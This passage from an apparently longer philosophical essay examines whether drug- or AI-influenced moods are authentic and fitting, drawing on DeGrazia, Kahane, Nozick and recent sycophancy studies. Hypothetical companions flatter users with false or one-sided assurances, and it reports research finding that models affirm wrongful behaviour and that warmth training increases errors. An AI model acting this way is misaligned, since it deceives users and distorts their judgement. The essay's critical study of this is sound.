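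Several philosophers have tried to settle the argument about drugs without deciding what the self is. In *Authenticity and Ambivalence* (2005), Erik Parens argued that critics and supporters of enhancement both want people to be authentic and differ mainly in how they understand that ideal. Critics tend to be grateful for characteristics they did not choose, while supporters tend to admire the human ability to shape a life. Parens later collected examples of the shared ideal in a book, some of which are described in a review published by the think tank IEET. Some poets thought that antidepressants removed an obstacle to their work, while others thought that the drugs cut them off from an essential part of themselves. An advertisement for the antidepressant Paxil used the same idea of a true self that critics use against such drugs, showing an "imprisoned patient" as an unfinished sculpture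 that the drug would release from the marble.

These examples show that people on both sides use the language of authenticity, but that doesn't mean the sides are close to agreeing about any particular drug. A poet who thinks melancholy is essential to her will still make the opposite decision from one who thinks it is an obstacle.

Levy (2011) went further, comparing people who take mood-altering drugs with transgender people who have surgery because they feel, for instance, that they are really women in men's bodies. The surgery changes them a great deal, but it brings their outward appearance into line with who they already were. If Prozac can work in a similar way, taking it can be authentic even on the view that each person has a true self. Such drugs pose little problem for the self-creation view anyway. Levy concluded that we can answer the worry about drugs without choosing between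 the two views.

In *One Man's Authenticity is Another Man's Betrayal*, his reply to Levy, Erler (2012) accepted that drugs can plausibly promote authenticity on either view. But he argued that some typical cases of enhancement have a different structure from the transgender cases and do not promote authenticity on the self-discovery view. Larry, for example, only wants to sell more cars and has never felt that a livelier salesman was trapped inside him. DeGrazia could still call his project authentic, but the drug would not reveal a hidden self. Levy's argument works for people like Tess and for some people like Linda, so the self-discovery view can't support a general objection to mood enhancement. Whether Larry's enhancement is authentic still depends on which view is right.

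### Artificial causes and real feelings

Another argument that a drug-induced mood isn't one's own is based on its cause. The philosopher David Pugmire imagined two colleagues, Nick and Rick, who quarrel constantly until they take a drug called Amity and immediately like each other. Pugmire thought their affection was artificial because it was caused by the drug, not by anything they had come to believe about each other.

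Felicitas Kraemer disagreed. She argued that "artificial" can describe how an emotion came about but not how it feels, since nobody can feel where an emotion came from. If a drug makes Peter feel proud, he is proud. If it gives him a sensation that differs from pride, he has some other feeling, not "artificial pride". People on Prozac generally told Kramer that they felt clear-headed and not drugged, and some felt more authentic than before. An artificial cause therefore doesn't guarantee an inauthentic emotion. This part of the argument also applies to chatbots, because a machine-written sentence that comforts someone is no more artificial as a cause than a symphony or a pill.

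Kraemer's own definition is harder to accept. She counts an emotion as authentic whenever the person experiencing it recognises it as their own and identifies with it. By this definition, no one can be mistaken about whether their emotion is authentic, and the man in the sect could have said that his devotion to the guru was his own. Kraemer reduces the difficulty by adding two standards, whether an emotion makes sense in the circumstances and whether it coheres with the person's emotional history. When an emotion fails either standard, the person can stop feeling that it is theirs. This may have happened to Philip, but by her definition his emotion was authentic until he stopped feeling that it was his.

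The President's Council discussed two examples in "Living Truly", a passage of *Beyond Therapy*. Sally, another of Kramer's patients, had been timid since childhood and had spent eighteen years in the same job. On Prozac she negotiated a promotion, dated several men and married one of them. She said her true personality had finally emerged, and she refused when her doctor suggested a pause in the medication. The second example is an imaginary young man who takes Ecstasy at a party and proposes to a woman there. His feeling may be exactly like the love he will one day have for someone else, but the Council called it fake, "neither true nor truly his". It isn't true because nothing about the woman inspired it, and it isn't truly his because he will no longer stand by it when the drug wears off.

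The Council judged Sally's case differently. It accepted that her happiness came from her husband and her job, and that Prozac had only enabled her to find them. It also said it would be unfair to claim that people on Prozac don't really love the partners they met while taking it. But it imagined her husband wondering whether he would still love her if she stopped taking the drug and became timid again, and it thought people like Sally might always wonder whether their happiness was fully theirs.

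This remaining worry is a weak objection to drugs. A man who married Sally after she had successful psychotherapy could ask the same questions about a relapse, and few people would conclude that the therapy had made her happiness less real. The distinction between enabling and producing happiness is more useful. Sally's drug helped her live in a way that made her happy, while the young man's drug produced the feeling by itself.

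### The limits of endorsement

Even if an artificial cause is not enough to make a mood inauthentic, the person's own endorsement of the mood may not settle whether it is authentic. In *Mental Disorder and the Concept of Authenticity*, Erler and Hope (2014) argued that people with mental disorders may autonomously or wholeheartedly endorse a characteristic without this settling whether it is authentically theirs. They concluded that an adequate account also needs some of the true-self view.

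Examples in Erler's dissertation extend the argument to people without a disorder. In one, a student composer with bold, original ideas has a narrow-minded but influential teacher. He decides to throw out everything personal in his work and write in the teacher's style, because it will help his career. He knows what he is doing, endorses it and doesn't lie about it, so he meets all of DeGrazia's conditions, yet many people would still call him inauthentic. Erler also thinks endorsement isn't necessary for authenticity. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and blames himself when he can't. He acts against his considered judgement, but his loyalty seems to show who he really is.

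*Becoming more oneself?*, a 2017 paper, studied patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had received deep brain stimulation through implanted electrodes. It considered whether patients could judge if a change had made them more themselves by asking whether they liked it. This helps up to a point, but someone might like a change only because it brings them closer to the person they would ideally be, which is different from becoming more oneself.

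The self-discovery view has difficulty saying which traits belong to the true self without simply picking the admirable ones. Erler describes a gay man in a religious community who sincerely regards his desires as sinful and works for years to suppress them. Liberal readers tend to say he is betraying his true self, while religious conservatives may say he would betray it by giving in. Erler concedes that such verdicts depend partly on values. If two observers can know all the facts about a man and still disagree about who he really is, calling part of him his "true self" may be a way of praising it. DeGrazia could say that the composer is an opportunist and the religious community is intolerant, and that neither fault has much to do with authenticity.

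Lucas (2014), in *Authenticity and Historicity*, took up the tension between these two views, and Erler and Hope (2014), in *Self-Discovery or Self-Creation*, answered that people who ask whether a trait is really theirs can't avoid the dilemma. But the two views may suit different decisions. Writing about patients who refuse life-saving treatment, Erler suggested in *Authenticity* that self-creation matters more for deciding whether others should respect a choice, and self-discovery for deciding how to live. That division seems sensible for mood enhancement too. Larry's doctor shouldn't try to protect a true self that Larry doesn't care about, but Larry might still ask himself whether he would miss it. People who believe in a true self don't have to reject the drugs, and Erler himself concludes that people could use mood enhancement in a fully authentic way.

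### A companion that draws out a shy person

Suppose Linda, who is shy and gloomy, tries a companion app instead of an antidepressant. She practises small talk with it and rehearses disagreeing with her boss. After some months she speaks up at work and accepts an invitation to dinner.

This is an easy case on DeGrazia's view, because Linda wanted to become more outgoing, stands behind that wish, and would probably not object to the influence if she thought about it. She could still fail the honesty condition if the companion writes her messages to the man she meets at dinner. He would be getting to know a wit that Linda doesn't have, and she would be in much the same position as the schoolboy with the southern accent. She could avoid this by practising with the companion and then writing her own messages.

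On the self-discovery view, the answer depends on the nature of Linda's shyness. If she has long felt that she had things to say but was too frightened to say them, the companion has done roughly what Levy thinks Prozac can do. If she is naturally quiet and was happy that way until the app's cheerful prompts made her feel deficient, she may have lost something. It would help to know whether her new ease extends beyond the app. Someone who talks freely to a companion but stays silent with everyone else has found a place where shyness doesn't matter, which may be pleasant but doesn't reveal much about who she is.

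The same fact matters for the Council's distinction between enabling and producing happiness. If Linda enjoys the dinner, her happiness comes from the people there, as Sally's came from her marriage. A companion that only makes her feel sociable for an evening gives her the feeling without the company of other people. It still differs from Ecstasy, because the conversation is at least about something and she won't disown it in the morning.

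Browne's finding about control probably favours the companion here. Wendy could not see what the drug was doing to her thoughts, whereas Linda can read every suggestion and reject it. But Linda can't see the company's instructions to the companion, and she may not notice a habit of mind she has picked up from hundreds of agreeable replies.

### Advice, atrophy and the extended mind

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, discuss authenticity in a related case, AI advisers that help people make decisions. "IA" stands for intellectual augmentation, their term for any improvement in decision-making or mental performance, including one that leaves a person's own abilities unchanged. A calculator, for example, gives someone the right answer without making them better at arithmetic. Similarly, a moral adviser that supplies conclusions could improve someone's decisions without improving their moral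 reasoning, which might even weaken from lack of practice.

Erler and Müller consider several replies, the simplest being that people needn't do everything for themselves. Their example is Theodore, who wants to invest his retirement savings but has no interest in learning how. Nobody would criticise him for leaving most of the work to a trustworthy adviser, human or artificial. Erler and Müller don't think this reply works for serious moral choices. Someone who always deferred to a machine on these, and could only repeat its reasons when asked, would have failed to develop an important part of being a person.

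A more radical reply uses the extended mind thesis, the claim that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. The philosopher Andy Clark, one of its original proponents, gave these conditions:

1. the resource is reliably available and the person typically uses it;
2. the person accepts its information more or less automatically;
3. the information is easy to get at when needed.

Suppose Theodore regularly consults a moral adviser app on his phone and always accepts its advice. If the app is part of his mind, then its reasoning is his own, and the charge of inauthenticity fails. Erler and Müller point out that this reply depends entirely on the controversial thesis that a device can be part of a person's mind.

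The thesis is also a weak test of whether an influence is one's own, because trust without scrutiny meets Clark's second condition, while DeGrazia asks whether the influence would survive scrutiny. The two tests are compatible if Theodore examined the adviser carefully before he began to rely on it. But someone who never examined it would meet Clark's conditions just as well, and so, in principle, would a sect member who carried the guru's sayings everywhere and never doubted them. The thesis also has the odd consequence that OpenAI would have removed part of some users' minds when it withdrew GPT-4o.

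Erler and Müller put more weight on the adviser's design. Lara and Deckers have proposed a "Socratic" adviser that prompts people to work out sounder moral opinions for themselves. Users can also reject a recommendation, or follow it only after considering the reasons given. This suggests a difference between a companion that asks Linda what she felt at the dinner and one that tells her. Answering the question could help her understand her own feelings better. If she always accepts the machine's description, she may get worse at noticing what she feels, though nobody has shown that this happens.

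### When the influence also changes the judge

An AI companion that always agrees is a harder case than one that encourages a shy person. Marta, a hypothetical nurse, tells her companion about her day each evening. When she complains about the hospital, it agrees that she deserves better, and when she complains about her sister, it agrees that her sister is selfish. At first Marta only wants someone to listen. A year later she wants to leave nursing and stop seeing her sister, and she regards friends who question this as unsupportive. She feels fine and is grateful to the companion.

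By Frankfurt's test, Marta's new wishes are her own because she endorses them without reservation. Someone who believes in a true self can still ask whether she has lost part of hers. If loyalty to her sister was part of who she was, she has lost it, even though she no longer minds. But the same facts also fit another account, in which her family taught her to put up with too much and the companion helped her admit what she had always wanted. An observer can't use the self-discovery view to determine which account is correct.

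DeGrazia's third condition, which depends on whether Marta would reject the influence on careful reflection, looks better suited to the case. But her standards have changed along with her wishes. If she judges by her present standards, she will approve of any influence powerful enough to win her over. If she judges by her standards of a year ago, the test rules out much ordinary growth, because people often come to value things they would once have dismissed.

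Requiring approval both before and after a change doesn't solve the problem if the change is gradual. Suppose Marta's concern for her sister's wishes could be rated from 0 to 10, and she would accept any single change of one point but refuse a larger one. Her companion's agreement moves her from 9 to 8, then to 7, and eventually to 1. She approves of each step just before and just after it, yet at 9 she would have refused to go straight to 1.

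Drugs can also change the standards by which people judge them. Kramer thought that Prozac had redefined what Tess considered essential to herself. If so, the drug had helped shape her judgment when she said that she was "not myself" without it. Unlike a drug, an AI companion can also give Marta reasons for her new wishes, answer her doubts as they arise and argue that her friends are wrong. She may even ask it to help her decide whether it has been good for her.

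Erler finds a related gap in DeGrazia's account, which at one point describes reflection as including discussion with people one trusts. The gay man in the religious community could have many such discussions and never change his mind, because everyone he trusts belongs to the community. He hears about other opinions only alongside a list of their faults. Erler proposes stricter conditions for reflection, which would rule out circumstances that keep someone from considering other viewpoints with some openness and impartiality. If Marta trusts the companion most, her reflection has the same defect.

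A stricter test for her might resemble the two weeks that the sect member spent with his relatives. She could stop using the companion for a while and talk to people who disagree with her, perhaps including her sister. She would also need to know that the company had instructed the companion to be supportive, since its agreement is poor evidence about her sister if it would have agreed with almost anything. The test can only show whether she can still take an opposing reason seriously. It can't give her standards that nobody has influenced, because her parents, friends and colleagues shaped the old ones. If she can take opposing reasons seriously and still wants to leave nursing, DeGrazia would have good grounds for calling the wish her own.

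A companion could also make the test easier to pass. If the companion had sometimes taken the sister's side, Marta's approval would be better evidence that her wishes were her own, even if those wishes had ended up the same.

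## Should feelings fit the facts?

Marta's companion agreed that her sister was selfish, but the companion may have been wrong. This objection is simpler, and it applies whether or not Marta's later wishes were her own. If the sister is in fact generous, Marta resents her for a fault she doesn't have, and the resentment is mistaken in much the way a false belief is.

The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, examined a similar complaint, that mood-lifting drugs might corrupt people's emotional lives because their feelings would stop reflecting what happens to them. He thought this complaint lay behind part of the concern about authenticity and was easier to assess, because it doesn't require defining a true self. He took it seriously but concluded it isn't a persuasive objection to mood drugs.

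### Reasons to feel

Hedonic reasons are reasons to bring about a feeling because it is pleasant, or to end it because it is painful. Nobody needs any other reason to take a painkiller for a headache. If these were the only reasons that applied to feelings, a safe pill that made people feel better would need no further defence. Many supporters of mood enhancement argue more or less this way.

Kahane thinks that people also have affective reasons, which are reasons to feel something because the situation merits it. A death merits grief, and a friend's recovery merits joy. He argues that such reasons can exist even though nobody can choose what to feel, because nobody can choose what to believe either, and there are obviously reasons for beliefs. He also argues that usefulness isn't the only reason feelings matter. Indignation is useful when it makes people stand up to wrongdoers, but someone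 about to die may have reason to feel satisfied with her life, or disappointed in other people, even if neither feeling can affect anything she does.

Grief brings the two sorts of reason into conflict, because it hurts but the loss merits it. Kahane believes most people give priority to the affective reason. If a nice vacation could prevent someone from grieving for a person they loved, few of us would think it right to go. He compares taking such a vacation to entering Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people pleasant experiences cut off from reality. This priority has limits, though. People comfort mourners partly because grief is painful, and they try to relieve grief that is longer or more intense than is reasonable. Affective reasons may also lose their priority when suffering is severe enough, which would explain why people sometimes keep very bad news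 from someone who is already unhappy.

The President's Council on Bioethics had made much the same point in 2003, using St. Augustine as its example. In the *Confessions*, Augustine described forcing back his tears when his mother died. The Council called his sadness a fitting response, neither hysterical nor coldly indifferent. It then imagined his doctor offering him a mood-brightening drug that would have let him mourn with less misery. It worried that people who suffer less than a death deserves may give the dead person less significance, since "nothing hurts only if nothing matters." But the Council accepted that some people can't respond fittingly to events without such drugs, and that in many therapeutic uses SSRIs probably reconnect how people feel with how they live.

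Augustine himself regarded his grief as partly a failing, because it showed too much concern for earthly things. The Council agrees with him about what happened but not about how much sorrow it merited, so whether a feeling is fitting depends on values as well as facts. But a feeling that rests on a factual mistake, such as resentment of a sister for something she never did, is unfitting on almost any view.

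Kahane applies the argument to a man who has lost his job and is growing desperate. Many people would say that he is depressed and suggest an antidepressant. On this account, calling him depressed is a judgement about fit, because it implies that he feels worse, or for longer, than his situation warrants. If his unhappiness is proportionate, the pill would relieve real suffering, but taking it seems wrong. Psychiatrists may not accept this account of depression. The diagnostic manual that the Council quoted lists significant distress or impairment as a criterion, and justified sadness can cause both. The argument works best for people whose unhappiness isn't severe enough for a diagnosis, and the enhancement debate is about those people.

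### Conforming to a reason and responding to it

A mood drug could make someone feel good when she ought to feel bad. It could also make her feel good when things are going well, and Kahane considers an objection even to this. Suppose a pill makes someone believe something important that happens to be true. Her belief agrees with the evidence, but she doesn't hold it because of the evidence, so it isn't justified. In Kahane's terms, she conforms to her reasons without responding to them. Similarly, if a drug makes her happy while her life is going well, her happiness may conform to her affective reasons, meaning her reasons for feeling as she does, without being a response to them.

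One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen to the feeling if the facts changed. A woman who is happy because her marriage is going well will become less happy if it starts to go badly. If her happiness comes only from a pill, it may continue regardless.

### Why the pill may still be acceptable

Conforming to a reason can be the best someone can do. Kahane imagines a man whose traditional upbringing makes him psychologically unable to believe in evolution, despite overwhelming evidence. It might be better for him to get the belief from a pill than never to have it. Similarly, someone whose inhibitions prevent her from grieving could have reason to bring on the grief artificially. Affective reasons can therefore support drugs that make people feel worse, which hedonic reasons alone rarely do.

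Besides causing pleasant feelings, mood drugs may make it easier to recognise and enjoy what is good, because mood influences how a person responds to many things. If a drug lifts a woman's gloom and she then laughs with her friends, she is responding to her friends. Kahane says that whether drugs work this way is partly an empirical question. Later evidence from healthy people is discouraging. In the escitalopram trial, the drug seemed to make volunteers' choices less sensitive to rewards, which is roughly the opposite of helping them respond to what is good. Talking treatments won't necessarily do better. Kahane suggests that some cognitive therapy, which aims to reduce negative thoughts, may work by repressing people's ability to respond to what is really bad.

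These replies don't help with drugs that dull justified sadness. A defender of such drugs could say that nobody knows what people ought to feel overall, such as whether strong emotions are better than moderate ones. Kahane considers this argument hasty, because people are confident about what they ought to feel in many particular cases, including grief.

Kahane prefers to argue that the good deserves more weight in feeling than the bad. Most people don't conclude that everyone should live in sober sadness, even though there is so much suffering in the world that it can seem depraved for anyone to be happy. They usually think it more important to relieve misery than to increase happiness when deciding how to act, but they think people's feelings should, on the whole, respond more to the good than to the bad. If they are right, a drug that directs someone's feelings towards the good moves those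 feelings in the right direction. Kahane thinks that even grief should leave room for fond memories, though he doesn't recommend constant cheerfulness.

This seems the weakest part of the argument. It rests on the intuition that goodness matters more than evil because evil is merely an obstacle to goodness. Someone who doesn't share it can say that people recommend cheerfulness because it is pleasant and useful, and Kahane ranks those reasons below affective ones. The argument is also about a person's general outlook, so it doesn't show that the man who lost his job should be less sad about losing it.

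The last reply is that feelings track facts badly even without drugs. Kahane cites research suggesting that people's usual levels of well-being differ for largely innate reasons, and that most people return to their usual level fairly soon after winning the lottery or losing a spouse, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. People don't get used to constant noise or physical pain, however, and close relationships seem to have lasting benefits. Still, the research suggests that there is no natural state in which everyone feels what they should for drugs to corrupt.

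How far this supports mood drugs depends on what is wrong with a person's feelings. A simple formula, which is not Kahane's own, can separate the possibilities:

feeling = baseline + sensitivity × value of the situation

Suppose that feelings fit the facts when a person has a baseline mood of 0 and a sensitivity to events of 1, so a misfortune of −4 merits a feeling of −4. Someone with a gloomy baseline of −3 feels −7 after the misfortune and only +1 after good news worth +4. A drug that adds 3 to her baseline corrects both responses. If a person whose baseline is already 0 takes the same drug, she feels only −1 after the misfortune. If she instead took a drug that halves her sensitivity, she would feel −2 after the misfortune and +2 after the good news, which resembles the blunting that some patients describe.

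Adaptation is a different fault, because the situation gradually stops affecting the feeling, and raising the baseline doesn't change that. The reply is therefore strong for Linda, who has been gloomy since childhood whatever her circumstances, and weak for Larry, who is usually happy already. This is close to Kahane's conclusion that drugs might improve the emotional responses of many people, but certainly not everyone.

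### A pill and two companions

Joan is a hypothetical payroll clerk who has lost her job after eleven years. Her employer was cutting staff and chose her partly because she kept making mistakes with new software. Her manager had warned her twice about these mistakes. She loved the job and is sad to have lost it, with good reason. But two nearby firms are hiring payroll clerks and offer training, and she has enough savings to last eight months.

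Suppose first that Joan takes a pill that works. She feels less sad, but she has neither learned anything nor been misled about her situation, because a pill conveys no information. Her brighter mood could affect what she notices, by helping her see the job advertisements or by making her careless about her savings. But she still knows why she lost her job, and she may notice that she feels strangely untroubled by it.

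Now suppose that she talks to an AI companion, which asks about her plans and points out the two vacancies and how long her savings will last. She had been too upset to think about either. She becomes more hopeful, although she is still sad about the job. Her hope is based on these facts, and the conversation improved her mood by helping her understand her situation better. A pill can't do this directly. Most of the objection to mood drugs therefore doesn't apply here, and her feelings may fit the facts better than they did before.

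A different companion assures Joan that she was the best clerk in the office, that the mistakes were the software's fault and that her manager felt threatened by her. She feels better after this conversation too, perhaps sooner. Her relief fits her new beliefs, but those beliefs are false. This is worse than the pill in one respect, because nothing seems out of place to her. She may even turn down the training she needs. The companion's flattery would also be wrong under some theories of manipulation, but her feelings would not fit the facts even if she had asked for it.

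Flattery doesn't have to be false, however. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes it as close to deception but distinct, since people often flatter by exaggerating or leaving out faults. The companion could truthfully praise Joan's punctuality and kindness to colleagues without ever mentioning the warnings, and she would still come away with the wrong idea of why she lost her job.

Encouragement can also be true by luck. If the helpful companion would have told Joan that her prospects were good even if they were bad, her hope conforms to the facts without responding to them. It can respond to them only if the companion is able to give her bad news.

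Joan may also have feelings about the companion itself. In *AI and emotion*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) considers a pill that produces the warm glow of having done something selfless. He thinks it is wrong to take the pill without having done the good deed, even for someone who knows the glow is fake, because a feeling with so much moral importance shouldn't be counterfeited. He argues that chatbots do something similar, because developers tune them to make users feel that someone cares about their concerns, and such feelings are apt only towards a person. He turned down paid work reviewing the reasoning of Anthropic's models because of this view.

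This objection applies even to the companion that told Joan the truth, and it is serious because chatbots in De Freitas's experiments seemed to relieve loneliness mainly by making people feel heard. Pruss allows people to use a chatbot for some other good and put up with a misplaced feeling as a side effect, so Joan could use the companion for information and find herself grateful to it. He also thinks that theatre audiences have, or should have, only hypothetical feelings about the characters, and some users may feel the same way about a companion. "Heard" can also mean only that the reply reflected what Joan had written, in which case her feeling is accurate. His argument is strongest against products that encourage her to believe that the companion worries about her.

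### How common flattery is and what it does to judgement

Researchers call the flattering companion's fault sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured it in 11 leading models, using 11,587 questions, disputes and statements about harmful behaviour. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on who was in the wrong. The members had voted against the poster every time, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. Across all the material, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

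Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

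Participants rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Many described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Joan might likewise mistake a chatbot's praise for an impartial assessment and believe it more readily than she would believe her mother. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

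The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the opposite side, so the gap between them could come from flattery that misled people, criticism that changed their minds, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. After one conversation about a conflict, the 1,099 participants in this test blamed the other person about as much, and could take that person's perspective about as well, whichever chatbot they had used. These questions differ somewhat from those Cheng and colleagues asked, but the result suggests that much of the earlier effect may have come from the criticism. If so, a flattering companion may harm Joan mostly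 by not telling her what she needs to hear.

Flattery over a longer period had a different effect. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations in three weeks, mostly about something unwise they had done or were considering. People felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot than after talking to the others, but their overall emotional well-being was no better. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others. Because people were assigned at random, it is unlikely that their friends were worse. The flattery had probably changed what they expected from a conversation, so the same friends seemed less satisfying.

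In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, but they tended to say it understood them best.

Sycophancy doesn't always make judgement worse. In the experiment described in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the standard model was measurably sycophantic, but people who consulted it made less polarised choices on average, and more accurate ones where there was a correct answer. A more sycophantic version reduced polarisation less. The useful information in the replies seems to have outweighed the flattery. The paper allows that the results may differ for questions closer to a person's ego or identity. Joan's question about why she lost her job is of this kind.

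### Training a model to be warm

A company could produce the flattering companion without meaning to. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher further trained five language models on 3,667 chatbot replies. Another model had rewritten the replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers then compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

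The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. In one example, a user mentions feeling down and says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

Two further tests suggest that the warmth caused the errors, not the extra training. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge, so most of them hadn't simply become less capable. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

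These results may not describe current products. The five models date from 2024, companies may use more sophisticated training, and factual quizzes differ from personal advice. But Ibrahim and colleagues also found early evidence that the warm models affirmed users too readily in personal matters. When they instructed models to be warm instead of training them to be, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent.

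The results also don't show that a kind answer has to be wrong. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied a reply's tone separately from its content, and a warm tone alone didn't make people surer that they were right. But training a model to sound warm can also change what it tells people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, though nobody yet knows whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. Until someone solves this problem, people like Joan are the most exposed to it because they are sad when they ask.

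### Kind untruths

Friends also console people with things that aren't quite true. Ibrahim and colleagues think models may have learned the habit from human writing, where people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. If it's acceptable for a friend to tell Joan that her old firm will regret losing her, it seems unfair to blame a chatbot for saying the same thing.

The sycophancy experiments don't fully answer this reply. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with people such as Reddit users, who don't know the person asking and have no reason to spare that person's feelings. Joan's friends would probably be kinder to her than Reddit users, and might well flatter her as much as a chatbot would. Many people also want this from their friends. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people what support they hoped for, the respondents valued understanding and validation much more from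 someone close to them than from an AI.

But when a friend exaggerates, part of Joan's comfort is well founded. The firm may not regret losing her, but her friend has come over to cheer her up and is plainly on her side, so her feeling of being cared for fits the facts. If Pruss is right that a chatbot can't care about her, that feeling doesn't fit the facts when a companion chatbot tells her the same thing. How well founded her comfort is then depends much more on whether what the chatbot says is true.

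Joan also knows that her friend is biased and can allow for it, and another friend or a former colleague may be blunter. People who call a flattering chatbot "objective" aren't allowing for its bias. Someone who relies on one AI companion every evening may hear no second opinion, and a small untruth that would be harmless if told once can become her settled view of what happened.

This doesn't rule out every untruth told out of kindness. Kahane suggests that affective reasons lose their priority at some level of suffering. If so, it may be right for a person or an AI to comfort Joan first on her worst night. Even then, a companion rarely needs to tell her anything false. It can acknowledge that losing a job after eleven years is a real loss and leave the manager's warnings for another day. It should bring up the warnings when she starts writing applications, because she needs to know why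 she lost her last job if she is to keep the next one.

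## What is wrong with contentment on demand?

Joan's sadness was useful as well as fitting, because someone who feels fine after losing a job she loved may not look very hard for another. This suggests a further complaint about mood enhancement, that contented people may put up with things they ought to change. The complaint would apply even to a pleasant feeling that a person had freely chosen and regarded as her own.

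The complaint combines two claims. People's lives may go worse because they are content with them, and society may lose the pressure for reform that unhappy people exert. Either claim can be true without the other. A factory worker who takes a pill to help him bear a dangerous job might be better off for it, even if the factory stays dangerous for longer because he and his colleagues have stopped complaining.

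### Soma

In Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, the government of a future World State gives its citizens a drug called soma. They take a little to get over a disappointment and more when they want a longer "holiday" from their lives. The President's Council on Bioethics compared soma to cocaine without the side effects or addiction. The people in the novel believe they are happy and never try to live differently because, according to the Council, they can no longer loathe their condition or yearn for another.

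The authorities also use soma to keep order. When an outsider called John throws away some hospital workers' soma ration and tells them they are free, they attack him. The police then spray soma vapour to calm everyone down.

The novel is a poor test of whether contentment itself is bad, though. The World State conditions its citizens from before birth to like the work it will give them, and it censors anything that might unsettle them. Nobody there has really chosen soma. Readers may be recoiling from the conditioning and the police, which would be just as objectionable without the drug.

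### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) described a case without coercion. The machine stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while in fact she is floating in a tank. She picks her experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and while inside she believes they are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. If nothing mattered except how life feels, she would have no reason to refuse.

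Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he suggested three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind. They may also want contact with something deeper than a world other people have made up.

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them. This doesn't prove that hedonism is false, because most people could be wrong about what is good for them.

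In 1989 Nozick added a case without a machine, arguing that parents would not want their child's happiness to depend on undetected deceptions, with admirers who snicker in private and a spouse who has secret affairs. He also thought that people care about the shape of a life. Most would prefer happiness that grows to happiness that declines, even if the total were the same, and would give up some of the total to get it. That preference gives a person some reason to tolerate discontent now if it leads to something better.

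But Nozick thought a temporary visit to the machine might teach someone something, or give pleasures that were "quite acceptable in limited doses." He noted that some people regard psychoactive drugs as "mere local experience machines," while others regard them as a way to reach a deeper reality. His argument is a strong objection to trading a whole life for pleasant experiences, but a much weaker one to spending an hour on them.

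### What people choose

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Their reasons weren't always relevant to well-being. About a third of those who refused rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, and some said they had responsibilities to other people.

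The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people who refuse the experience machine are mostly attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. In an experiment that The Chronicle of Higher Education described, he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole lives had been a program in the machine, and to choose between staying connected and returning to reality. When they knew nothing about their real life, 54% chose reality. When their real life was in a maximum security prison, 13% did, and when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did.

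Someone who cared only about reality would leave the machine in all three cases, and someone who cared only about pleasure would presumably leave for Monaco. De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also pointed to people who find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. This example is weaker because people in Second Life are often talking to one another.

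The experiment was also small. 24 people considered the prison version and 3 of them chose reality, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%. Weijers reports another critic's objection that De Brigard's cases treated relationships differently from Nozick's. Students who left the machine would lose everyone they remembered, which could be a better reason for staying than inertia.

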